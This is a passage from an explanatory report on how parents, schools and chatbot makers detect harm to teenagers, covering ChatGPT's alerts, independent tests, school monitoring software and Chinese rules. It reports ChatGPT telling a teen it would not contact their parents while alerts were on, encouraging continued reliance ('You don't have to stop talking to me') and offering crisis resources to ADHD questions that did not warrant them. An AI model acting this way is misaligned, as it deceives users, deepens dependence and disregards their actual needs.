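The company has since added other reasons for sending alerts. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. According to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of the same announcement, these alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August, OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17.

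In May 2026 OpenAI extended alerts to adult users with an optional feature called Trusted Contact, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message asking them to check in with the user.

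| | Alerts to parents | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Parent and teenager | User and contact |
| Grounds for an alert | Self-harm, disordered eating, violence | Suicide |
| Human review before an alert | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating; may differ for violence | Yes |
| Notice to the user before review | Not mentioned in OpenAI's instructions | Yes |
| What the recipient learns | The type of concern | That suicide came up in a worrying way |
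| Who can end the arrangement | Either person; OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does | Either person |

The table is based on two current OpenAI help pages, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The original announcement of Trusted Contact referred to self-harm in general, but the help page now mentions only suicide. Neither feature shows the recipient any part of the conversation. OpenAI warns parents that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

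All these grounds concern acute danger, mainly suicide and self-harm, so they would not cover a teenager who told ChatGPT every night that it was their only friend.

### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group concerned with children and technology, tested the alerts through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half of them before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half afterwards.

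To find out what triggers an alert, they created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent account before starting. They played four characters: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. Each conversation lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about the danger, but none produced an alert.

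The team did receive alerts on two accounts that it was using for a broader set of mental health prompts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which of these prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

| | New accounts | Account used before the launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | More than a dozen | 1 | 1 |
| Type | Free | Paid | Paid |
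| Testing | One conversation each, up to an hour | 990 prompts over several weeks | 450 prompts |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | All conversations included explicit danger | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | – | Three hours and three days | Under an hour |

The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on how much an account has discussed sensitive topics over time, rather than on how serious any one statement is. The two alerts sent after the launch didn't include when the conversation took place. Testers went on discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on the same account, but OpenAI sent no more alerts.

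### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejected the findings. In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) quotes a spokesperson who welcomed independent evaluation but did not believe that the testing "accurately reflects how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice". OpenAI's main objection was that linking two accounts can take several hours, and that much of the testing took place before the linking had finished. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the company told the Associated Press this problem could apply to "the bulk" of the tests and make the findings inaccurate.

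Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a fuller explanation from OpenAI, which says the delay happens only once, while it checks the adult's identity to avoid linking a teenager to the wrong person. After that check, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in under an hour.

In response to other criticisms, OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information shown to users under 18 during the period. It said that its age prediction is designed to wait for several signals. It also said that it intentionally lets teenagers leave Study Hours, a setting that starts their chats in a tutoring mode.

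OpenAI had told the Institute about the linking delay, which is about three hours, when it reviewed a draft before publication. The Institute's staff then checked their records and found that only some of the accounts had passed that limit. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR that several of those accounts had still produced no alerts (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from makers of some of the products it evaluates, and ABC News names OpenAI among Common Sense Media's funders. OpenAI also consulted the group on its parental controls in 2025. These ties might soften the verdict, although an advocacy group also has reasons to publish striking results.

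### How much the missing alerts prove

The linking delay accounts for some of the missing alerts but, if the Institute's records are right, not all of them. The delay is also a weakness in itself. OpenAI updated its help page to mention it only after the test. Until then, a parent who had just linked accounts had little reason to suspect that the alerts weren't working yet.

The Institute doesn't say how many of its accounts had passed the three-hour limit. If six had, and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations could be as high as 39% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If only three had, it could be as high as 63%. The test is good evidence that OpenAI can miss explicit statements of danger, but it gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

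The evidence that account history matters is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, had many more conversations and had probably been active for longer. One alert is hard to reconcile with the theory. It came from a test on 28 August, three days after the post-launch testing began, so the account can't have had weeks of history unless testers had used it before the launch.

Human reviewers could also be responsible. A reviewer who sees a new account's first messages describe a crisis may suspect a prank or a test. Software that weighs an account's history might discount those messages too, because little else distinguishes a sincere statement from a joke or a story. Discounting new accounts would be a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but dangerous for a teenager who opens an account because they are in trouble.

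The Institute also worries about teenagers who have used ChatGPT for months, but only for homework and hobbies. It could test this by using linked accounts for ordinary schoolwork for a month, then having one crisis conversation on each. If those accounts produced alerts and new accounts didn't, even when enough time had passed since linking, the age of the account would matter more than a history of distress.

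Reports of "two alerts in 450 prompts" make the system look worse than it was. OpenAI alerts parents to a concern about their child, not to every message that raises it. Only 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, and some of those concerned problems such as psychosis or substance use, which aren't grounds for an alert. OpenAI sent one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic. The second followed a test on 11 September, a day after the company switched on alerts of that kind. These alerts were roughly what OpenAI had promised. The lack of further alerts is a better reason for criticism, because a parent who had spoken to their child after the first alert would not have known that the conversations were continuing.

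The test could not measure false alarms, because every conversation on the new accounts described a crisis. Testers could write harmless conversations that resemble a crisis, such as a short story about suicide or a question about how to support a friend, and see whether OpenAI sends an alert. That would reveal some kinds of false alarm but not how often they happen, which depends on what real teenagers write.

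ChatGPT's replies to the testers, which are separate from the alerts, sometimes omitted a crisis resource when one was warranted and sometimes offered one when it wasn't. The psychiatrists identified 201 distinct prompts that warranted a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a professional or another medical resource in 74% of its replies to these prompts, compared with 77% before. It also offered one in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted it. The Institute did not measure how consistently its raters scored the replies, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the small decline is weak evidence that the new settings made the replies worse.

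OpenAI's figures on hotline information don't resolve the disagreement. The company could have displayed the information more often because more teenagers were in distress, or because it showed it to more people who didn't need it. A more useful figure would be the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a hotline.

### What happens when the concern is attachment

ChatGPT responds to attachment with milder measures, such as reminders to take a break. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts sent after the launch. Each came in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers sent almost 400 prompts across several chats.

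The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of one chat, not on total time. If so, OpenAI has chosen a weak signal, since session length did not distinguish the dependent young adults from the others in Milton and colleagues' survey.

ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a threat from someone else, such as a stranger online, but it rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the friends' concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

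### No published counts

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many alerts it has sent, how many conversations its reviewers have read, or how often the software or the reviewers were wrong. The Institute similarly complains that OpenAI has released no safety data for individual features.

Some of these figures should be easy to produce. Each time reviewers reject a flag, they record a probable false alarm by the software, so OpenAI could report the share they reject. It could also ask parents and trusted contacts whether the concern was real, although they may not always know. Finding missed cases would take more work, as it would for the company's attachment classifier.

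Numbers would also show whether the review team can keep up. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, the same percentage as for heightened attachment. The company now claims more than a billion weekly users. If the percentage hasn't changed, at least 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

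Most of them probably have no linked parent or trusted contact, but if 1% do, there would be about 15,000 people to review each week. At ten minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. A small team could cope only if the software flagged far fewer cases, which would require a higher threshold and miss more people. OpenAI hasn't said where it sets the threshold or how the size of the team affects it.

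Low enrolment also limits what the alerts can achieve. If one in ten teenage users had a linked parent, and the system caught 80% of emergencies among those users, it would catch only 8% of emergencies among all teenage users.

### Predicting suicide and responding to what someone says

Psychiatric researchers have spent years trying to predict who will attempt suicide, with poor results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of software that predicts suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, but the PPV was only 6% to 17% in the populations studied. The paper concluded that such software is too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients should get treatment.

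In the general population, the PPV would be much lower still. If ten of every 100,000 users died by suicide within a year, software at the top of both ranges would flag eight of them and about 5,000 other people, or roughly 600 false alarms for every correct flag.

These figures don't measure how well OpenAI's alerts work, because they are for software that predicts risk rather than detecting statements of intent. Prediction software typically uses facts such as diagnoses and earlier hospital visits to estimate risk over the following months or years, and the person may have said nothing about suicide. OpenAI's software looks for people who are talking about it now.

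Predictions and alerts also differ in what counts as a correct flag. A prediction is wrong if the person never attempts suicide. But an alert about a teenager who tells a chatbot that they want to die is correct even if they would never have acted on it, because they need help. By that standard, the PPV of OpenAI's alerts could be far above 17%.

Stated intent is still an imperfect signal. People write about suicide in fiction and school essays, on behalf of a friend or as a joke. Some people in danger never mention it. Only three of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts.

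If OpenAI does rely on account history, its alerts may become more like predictions. Earlier conversations can help a reviewer judge whether a statement is sincere. But software that inferred danger from weeks of low mood alone would, like the software in the meta-analysis, flag many people who were never going to harm themselves, and reviewers would have no clear statement to check.

### Working out who is a teenager

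According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically applies protective settings for teenagers to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. The software considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how they use the account, and what they talk about.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage settings.

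OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra content protections in the meantime. The test lasted only one week, so the accounts might still have switched later. Waiting for several signals also makes some sense, since an adult might write in a child's voice for a story, or a parent might ask a question on a child's behalf.

However, two weeks is a long time to treat a self-declared 13-year-old as an adult. The delay also fits poorly with OpenAI's 2025 statement that it would apply teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. Mistakenly applying those settings to an adult does limited harm, because the adult can verify their age and get the ordinary settings back. Teenagers are also far more common among ChatGPT users than people in a suicidal crisis, so identifying teenagers with the same error rates as crisis detection would produce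 a much higher PPV.

Even when ChatGPT correctly predicts that a user is a teenager, it doesn't send alerts unless the teenager has linked a parent's account. A teenager who registered as an adult to avoid supervision is unlikely to agree to that.

### Mistaken alerts and missed ones

OpenAI tells parents very little to protect users' privacy, which makes a false alarm harder to resolve. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT about suicide for an essay on *Hamlet*, and both the software and the reviewer misread the conversation. The parent learns only that their child may have discussed suicide. They can't read the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't share it. The Institute wants alerts to include the time and more detail. The time would help a parent judge how urgent the alert is and reveal little, but further detail would expose more of a private conversation, even when the alert is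 mistaken.

A mistaken alert can also damage trust. In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed this and kept talking could reasonably feel deceived when an alert arrived. They might then stop confiding in the chatbot and not confide in anyone else. In the US survey of adolescents and young adults, most of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Teenagers who want to avoid another alert can also unlink their account or switch to a chatbot that doesn't send any. Nobody appears to have measured how many do.

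Some teenagers are in danger from their parents. The Institute's 14-year-old character lived with an abusive father, and her mother was dead. One of the published test messages warns that contacting her father would put her in immediate danger. The Institute counts the missing alert as a failure, but if her father was the linked parent, sending it might have been worse. A hotline or a child protection worker would have been a safer choice. A reviewer who read the whole conversation might decide not to alert the father, but OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether reviewers are allowed to do that or what they would do instead.

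Trusted Contact reduces these risks because adults choose who receives an alert and learn that one may be sent. But users need someone to nominate, and a person whose chatbot has replaced everyone else in their life may have nobody.

If the alerts miss a real emergency, someone can die. A missed emergency can also leave a family worse off than having no alerts, because parents who expect a warning may watch less closely. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), a member of the Institute's team, mentions at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide.

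Because lives may be at stake, OpenAI can defend tolerating many false alarms if correct alerts help. The company cites expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide. That is a good reason to expect some benefit, but it isn't evidence that a message from a chatbot company leads to a helpful conversation.

OpenAI will also hear more about missed emergencies than about mistaken alerts, because a missed emergency can end in a lawsuit, while a mistaken alert usually stays within the family. That gives the company a reason to send more alerts without finding out what harm the mistaken ones do.

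OpenAI could test different ways of delivering alerts, though it couldn't ethically withhold them at random from people in acute danger. For example, it could tell a randomly chosen half of teenagers that an alert may be coming, as it already does with adults, and see whether they are more likely than the other half to talk to a parent first.

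## What parents, teachers and school software can see

ChatGPT alerts only parents who have linked an account, and only when a teenager seems to be in acute danger. Someone close to the teenager has to notice slower kinds of harm. Clinicians and state governments now publish lists of signs to look for, and many schools pay for software that scans what pupils type.

### Warning signs and their other causes

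Published lists of warning signs are similar. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* gives parents five: withdrawal from friends and family, loss of interest in hobbies, mood changes, falling grades, and a preference for AI over people. UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, written by three clinicians, adds increasing time spent with chatbots and distress when access is limited. ConsumerAffairs' *What do parents do when kids turn to AI chatbots for advice?* adds secrecy. Dr Prerna Kohli's website adds changes in sleep, but she concedes that changes in sleep, marks and temper happen "when something is wrong regardless of the cause".

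No study appears to have tested any of these signs in teenagers against an independent measure of harm from chatbots. The closest evidence comes mostly from adults and concerns dependence or depression.

| Sign | Closest evidence | How it arises without harm from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from people | Adults who spent longer on ChatGPT in Fang and colleagues' trial socialised slightly less | Depression, anxiety, bullying |
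| Low mood | None that separates cause from effect | In 2020, about a quarter of surveyed Missouri students were often or always very sad |
| Secrecy | None | Most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody |
| Late nights | Sehgal and colleagues' more depressed users had more of their chats at night | Worry, homework, games |
| Distress when access ends | Questionnaire items that users answer about themselves | Anger at losing a phone for any reason |
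| Growing use | Milton and colleagues' dependent young adults reported larger increases | Exams, a new hobby |
| Falling grades | None | Almost any difficulty at home or school |

The Missouri figure, from The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, shows how little low mood reveals by itself. Suppose a chatbot has harmed ten pupils in a school of 1,000, and eight of them are often very sad. If a quarter of the school is often very sad, only eight of those 250 pupils have been harmed by a chatbot, a PPV of about 3%. Checking whether a sad pupil uses chatbots would help only a little, because most teenagers do.

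Secrecy is a poor sign of harm for a similar reason. Based on the US survey of adolescents and young adults, a parent who treated silence about asking a chatbot for mental health advice as evidence of harm would suspect about one young person in eight. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share asking for such advice rose by more than 40% in a year. Monitoring may also make teenagers more secretive. Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students' Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* quotes an essay describing a Dutch study in which monitored teenagers were more secretive and less likely to ask for help, although parents may also monitor secretive children more.

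Distress when access ends seems a more specific sign, but a parent usually has to cut off the chatbot to see it, which can be dangerous. During an outage, one teenager asked on Reddit how they were supposed to hold back thoughts of suicide.

The lists are more useful for spotting that a teenager is struggling than for working out why. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, tells parents worried about changes in mood or behaviour to see the family doctor. That is good advice whether or not a chatbot is responsible. It also urges parents to consider removing companion apps altogether. The cause matters more for that decision, because a depressed teenager might lose something that was helping.

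### What parents know about chatbot use

Many parents don't know whether their child uses a chatbot. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. In the survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots. Of the parents, 51% said their teenager used them, 18% said their teenager didn't, and about three in ten weren't sure.

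The gap of 13 percentage points may understate how many parents are unaware, because some parents who said yes could have been wrong. Based on the published totals, between 20% and 77% of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites other research that found a figure of 64%, which is within that range. Pew has answers from both the parent and the teenager in each pair, so it could calculate the exact share.

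Adults may also know that a teenager uses a chatbot but know little about what they use it for. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions from Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents. A language model coded the posts, and the researchers checked its coding against that of human coders on 100 of them.

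| Subject of the post | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice from outside the conversation. Parents can notice hours of late-night use, and explicit messages stand out when they read the log, but a chat about a quarrel with a friend doesn't draw attention in either way. The parents' methods depend on the same clues. Of their posts, 39% described restricting access and 37% described supervision, usually reading chat logs, but only 3% described using the chatbot with their child. One parent knew that their daughter was deleting her chats.

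The explanation is plausible, but the posts can't establish it, because what each group writes about is only loosely related to what it knows. Parents tend to post when they have discovered something alarming, and a parent who knows that a chatbot comforts their child has little reason to ask strangers about it. Some of the parents' posts are also about young children.

In the posts, teenagers and parents seem to understand withdrawal differently. Teenagers described chatbots displacing friends, partners and parents, while parents mostly described their child no longer confiding in them. A parent whose child still talks at dinner might therefore miss that the child has stopped seeing friends.

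### How far parents, teachers and teenagers agree

Adults' and children's accounts of emotional problems agree only weakly. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* summarises a meta-analysis of 341 studies in which the average correlation between informants was 0.28. It was 0.30 for outward problems such as aggression and 0.25 for inward ones such as anxiety and low mood. Agreement was better when both informants knew the child in the same setting, as two parents do.

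| Study | Parent and child | Teacher and child | Parent and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis from 1987, all problems | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Chinese children and teenagers, emotional symptoms | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Chinese children and teenagers, all difficulties | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

These figures come from *The validity, reliability and normative scores*, a study of a widely used questionnaire in China. A 2026 meta-analysis by Giannakopoulos and Prassou, *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*, found correlations of about 0.33 between caregivers' and adolescents' reports, even though inattention and restlessness are fairly easy to see.

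A correlation of 0.25 is little help in picking out individuals. It is only slightly stronger than the link between time on ChatGPT and reduced socialising in the four-week trial, which was also too weak to identify the people affected.

Adults also tend to report fewer problems than pupils do. In *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents*, 1,904 pupils scored themselves at 34.5 on average across 90 shared questions. Their parents scored them at 24.1 and their teachers at 20.2.

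Parents often miss even suicidal thoughts. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation* asked young Latino people in the US and their caregivers the same questions. About 13% of the young people reported thoughts of killing themselves. Caregivers reported such thoughts for 38% of this group (the sensitivity) and reported none for 97% of the others (the specificity). The percentages fit a sample of about 120 pairs, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. In a smaller clinical sample, *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents* found that parents had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 82%.

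All of this assumes the young person's answer is true, which is reasonable for private thoughts. It would be less reasonable for harm from a chatbot, since someone who is losing friends because of it may acknowledge it later than others do. No study appears to have measured how well parents, teachers and teenagers agree about such harm.

### How school monitoring works

School software can see the text, which parents usually cannot. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools, including Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly, Lightspeed Systems and Bark. Most scan email, documents and web browsing on school accounts or devices, and 12 of the 14 do so around the clock.

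An alert usually begins when software finds worrying language. At some companies, an employee then reads the passage and checks whether the software made a mistake. If it didn't, the company contacts a school official, who may speak to the pupil, phone the parents or call the police. The companies Gaggle and Netsweeper say they contact the police themselves after hours when they think it necessary.

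Only six of the 14 companies' websites mentioned human reviewers. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without them, but Lawrence Public Schools, a former customer in Kansas, says that Gaggle combines AI with "trained safety experts". The researchers relied on what companies published about themselves, so more than six may use human reviewers.

Several companies now scan chatbot conversations too. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* says one of the company's products captures whole conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and another can raise alerts about conversations with Claude. According to Gizmodo, Lightspeed told Bloomberg that 45.9% of the problematic interactions it found were on Character.AI and 37% were on ChatGPT. These figures don't show which service is riskier, because they don't account for how much pupils used each one.

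Klein (2026) reports in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* that Securly analysed nearly 1.2 million exchanges between pupils and AI in more than 1,300 districts over about 12 weeks. The company flagged 2% of them as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, compared with 0.4% of internet searches. Its chief executive said it was too early to explain the difference, but noted that Securly had spent years refining its system for searches and had only just begun on AI. If chats were no more worrying than searches, at least four in five of the chat flags would be false. But pupils may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search box.

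One flagged pupil had asked for help writing an email telling their mother about having suicidal thoughts. The flag was correct, and Securly identified the pupil to the district. But the pupil was already trying to tell an adult, and a call from an official could easily have reached the mother before the email did.

None of the published categories covers attachment to a chatbot, so a pupil who told a chatbot every evening that it was their only friend might not trigger an alert. The software would also often have no record of the conversation, because only one of the 14 companies said it monitored smartphone apps. Pupils who have no computer of their own are the most exposed to monitoring, and those with a private phone can avoid most of it.

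### What happened after the alerts

Companies don't publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from school districts. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for its investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 caused by homework.

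If the officials were right, that implies a PPV of a little over a third. That would be respectable for a rare danger, but the officials were sorting alerts of every kind, from nude images to threats, so the PPV for suicide risk could be much higher or lower. If Gaggle's staff had already reviewed the alerts, the officials still judged nearly two-thirds of them unfounded. Nobody examined pupils who weren't flagged, so the figures can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

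Other districts' figures vary enormously.

| District | Alerts | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | Almost two-thirds judged non-issues; students sued |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 pupils flagged in a year, about 10% of enrolment | Meetings with counsellors or the principal |
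| New Franklin, Missouri | Hundreds of thousands since 2022, with about 400 pupils | Some pupils referred for help |

The Vancouver figure comes from *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press that Value the Markets republished. Relative to enrolment, the number of pupils Vancouver flagged each year was at least 80 times the number of alerts Polk County received. Polk County may have counted only the alerts that reached its safety programme, and a gap this wide probably reflects settings and record-keeping far more than differences between the pupils. New Franklin's software, a free version of Bark, has produced at least 500 alerts per pupil, more than any school could investigate.

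In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to a hospitalisation, 72 in all, under a state law that lets the authorities have someone's mental health assessed against their will. These were not necessarily all emergencies, since the authorities can order an assessment for someone who turns out to be safe. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

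A false alarm can seriously harm a pupil. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle picked up an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and kept her in jail overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a 2023 Tennessee law requires any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately, and several other states have also become stricter about threats to schools.

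These harms may affect some groups more than others. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which The Pitch describes, 55% of LGBTQ+ students said that flagged activity had got them or someone they knew into trouble, compared with 41% of other students. Because the question included acquaintances, the percentages don't show how often students got into trouble.

Alerts also take up the time of the people who are supposed to help. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* reports that Lawrence's superintendent acknowledged staff were unprepared and overwhelmed when Gaggle arrived. In Neosho, Missouri, the director of counselling spent about a quarter of his hours on alerts and other counsellors about a third, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024).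 An administrator there once arrived at work to find 26 alerts triggered by pupils researching suicide for a class.

Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring, as Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

### Lives saved and the missing evaluations

The most persuasive evidence for the software also comes from Neosho. One night a 16-year-old there texted a friend that she planned to overdose. The alert went to the school's head counsellor, who called the police. By the time an officer and the girl's mother reached her, she had taken about 15 pills. In an earlier Neosho case, a counsellor drove to a pupil's home after an alert and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* reports both the overdose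 and a false alarm in Connecticut, where three officers woke a 17-year-old over a poem she had written years earlier.

GoGuardian claims that its software has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm, and that youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use it. The first figure depends on what would have happened without an alert, which the company can't observe. The second compares counties that may differ in income, health care and much else.

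Neosho's own record is harder to dismiss, because the district averaged two student suicides a year before adopting the software and had none for four years afterwards. If suicides had continued independently at the old rate, the chance of four years without one would be about one in 3,000. But thousands of districts use such software, and those with striking records are more likely to attract attention. Neosho may also have adopted it after an unusually bad period. The counsellor who introduced the software partly credits a community programme that taught pupils how to cope and where to find help.

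Independent research has not established how accurately monitoring software identifies at-risk students. In a 2024 essay for TIME, researchers from RAND wrote that no study had checked whether flagged students were really at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in January 2025 that there was too little data to judge how well the tools identify students at risk of suicide. The Independent reports that no independent study has shown a measurable fall in suicide or violence. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, which covers more than five million children, but research based on a company's alerts can't show how many of those alerts were correct.

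A proper test could borrow the design that Sittig and colleagues used in Dutch hospitals, with clinicians interviewing pupils.

### Would combining the two help?

A parent or teacher can tell whether a teenager still sees friends, sleeps and hands in homework, but seldom knows what part, if any, the chatbot plays. School software captures some of the text of the conversations and almost nothing else. Combining the two sources seems likely to work better, and some schools already do this. In New Franklin, staff consider each alert alongside what they know about the pupil and prioritise pupils who repeatedly trigger alerts.

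Psychologists recommend asking several informants about a child's problems, and *Does Bullying Occur behind Closed Doors?* notes that each may contribute valid information that the others lack. This supports combining sources, but no study appears to have measured whether doing so makes flags about chatbots more accurate.

Suppose a chatbot has harmed 100 of 10,000 pupils, and software flags 60% of those pupils and wrongly flags 3% of the others. If parents notice harm at the rates found in the study of suicidal thoughts, they notice 38% of the harmed pupils and worry wrongly about 3% of the others.

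| Who has to raise a concern | Harmed pupils found | Others flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| Parent | 38 | 297 | 11% |
| Either one | 75 | 585 | 11% |
| Both | 23 | 9 | 72% |

Requiring both software and parents to flag a pupil makes the flags much more reliable but misses three-quarters of the harmed pupils. The 72% also assumes that software and parents make unrelated mistakes, but depression would lead both to wrongly flag some of the same pupils. A depressed pupil may write about loneliness and stop going out, whether or not a chatbot has done any harm. If all the false alarms came from 990 depressed pupils, both sources would wrongly flag about 89 of them, and the PPV would fall to 20%.

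Telling those pupils apart from the harmed ones requires knowing what changed first and what part the chatbot played. The teenager is most likely to know, and the clinicians at UMass Chan Medical School advise parents to start with an open question about what their teenager discusses with chatbots. About four in ten parents in Pew's survey had never talked to their teenager about chatbots.

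## China's duty to act on signs of dependence

School monitoring software and ChatGPT's alerts screen for acute danger, and their makers can choose whether to look for dependence that develops gradually. But China now requires a provider to respond if it finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent on its chatbot. The requirement is in the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July.

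The rules changed a good deal between the draft and the final text. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation of the draft, and *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa, is a Japanese translation of the final text.

### Which services the rules cover

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction". They don't cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless these involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad.

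The rule could be read to include or exclude a general assistant that helps a user with spreadsheets and also consoles them. Just Security calls the rule's central phrase murky and notes that the rule leaves much of the judgement to providers.

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still in draft. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. The test could discourage companies from looking for distress. A chatbot that doesn't recognise emotions can't adjust its replies to them either, so it would meet at most one condition and fall outside the rules.

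### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 27 December 2025, and its notice (2025) invited comments until 25 January.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate people and interact emotionally | Only those with sustained emotional interaction |
| Assessing users | Providers must assess emotions and level of dependence | No such instruction, but providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence |
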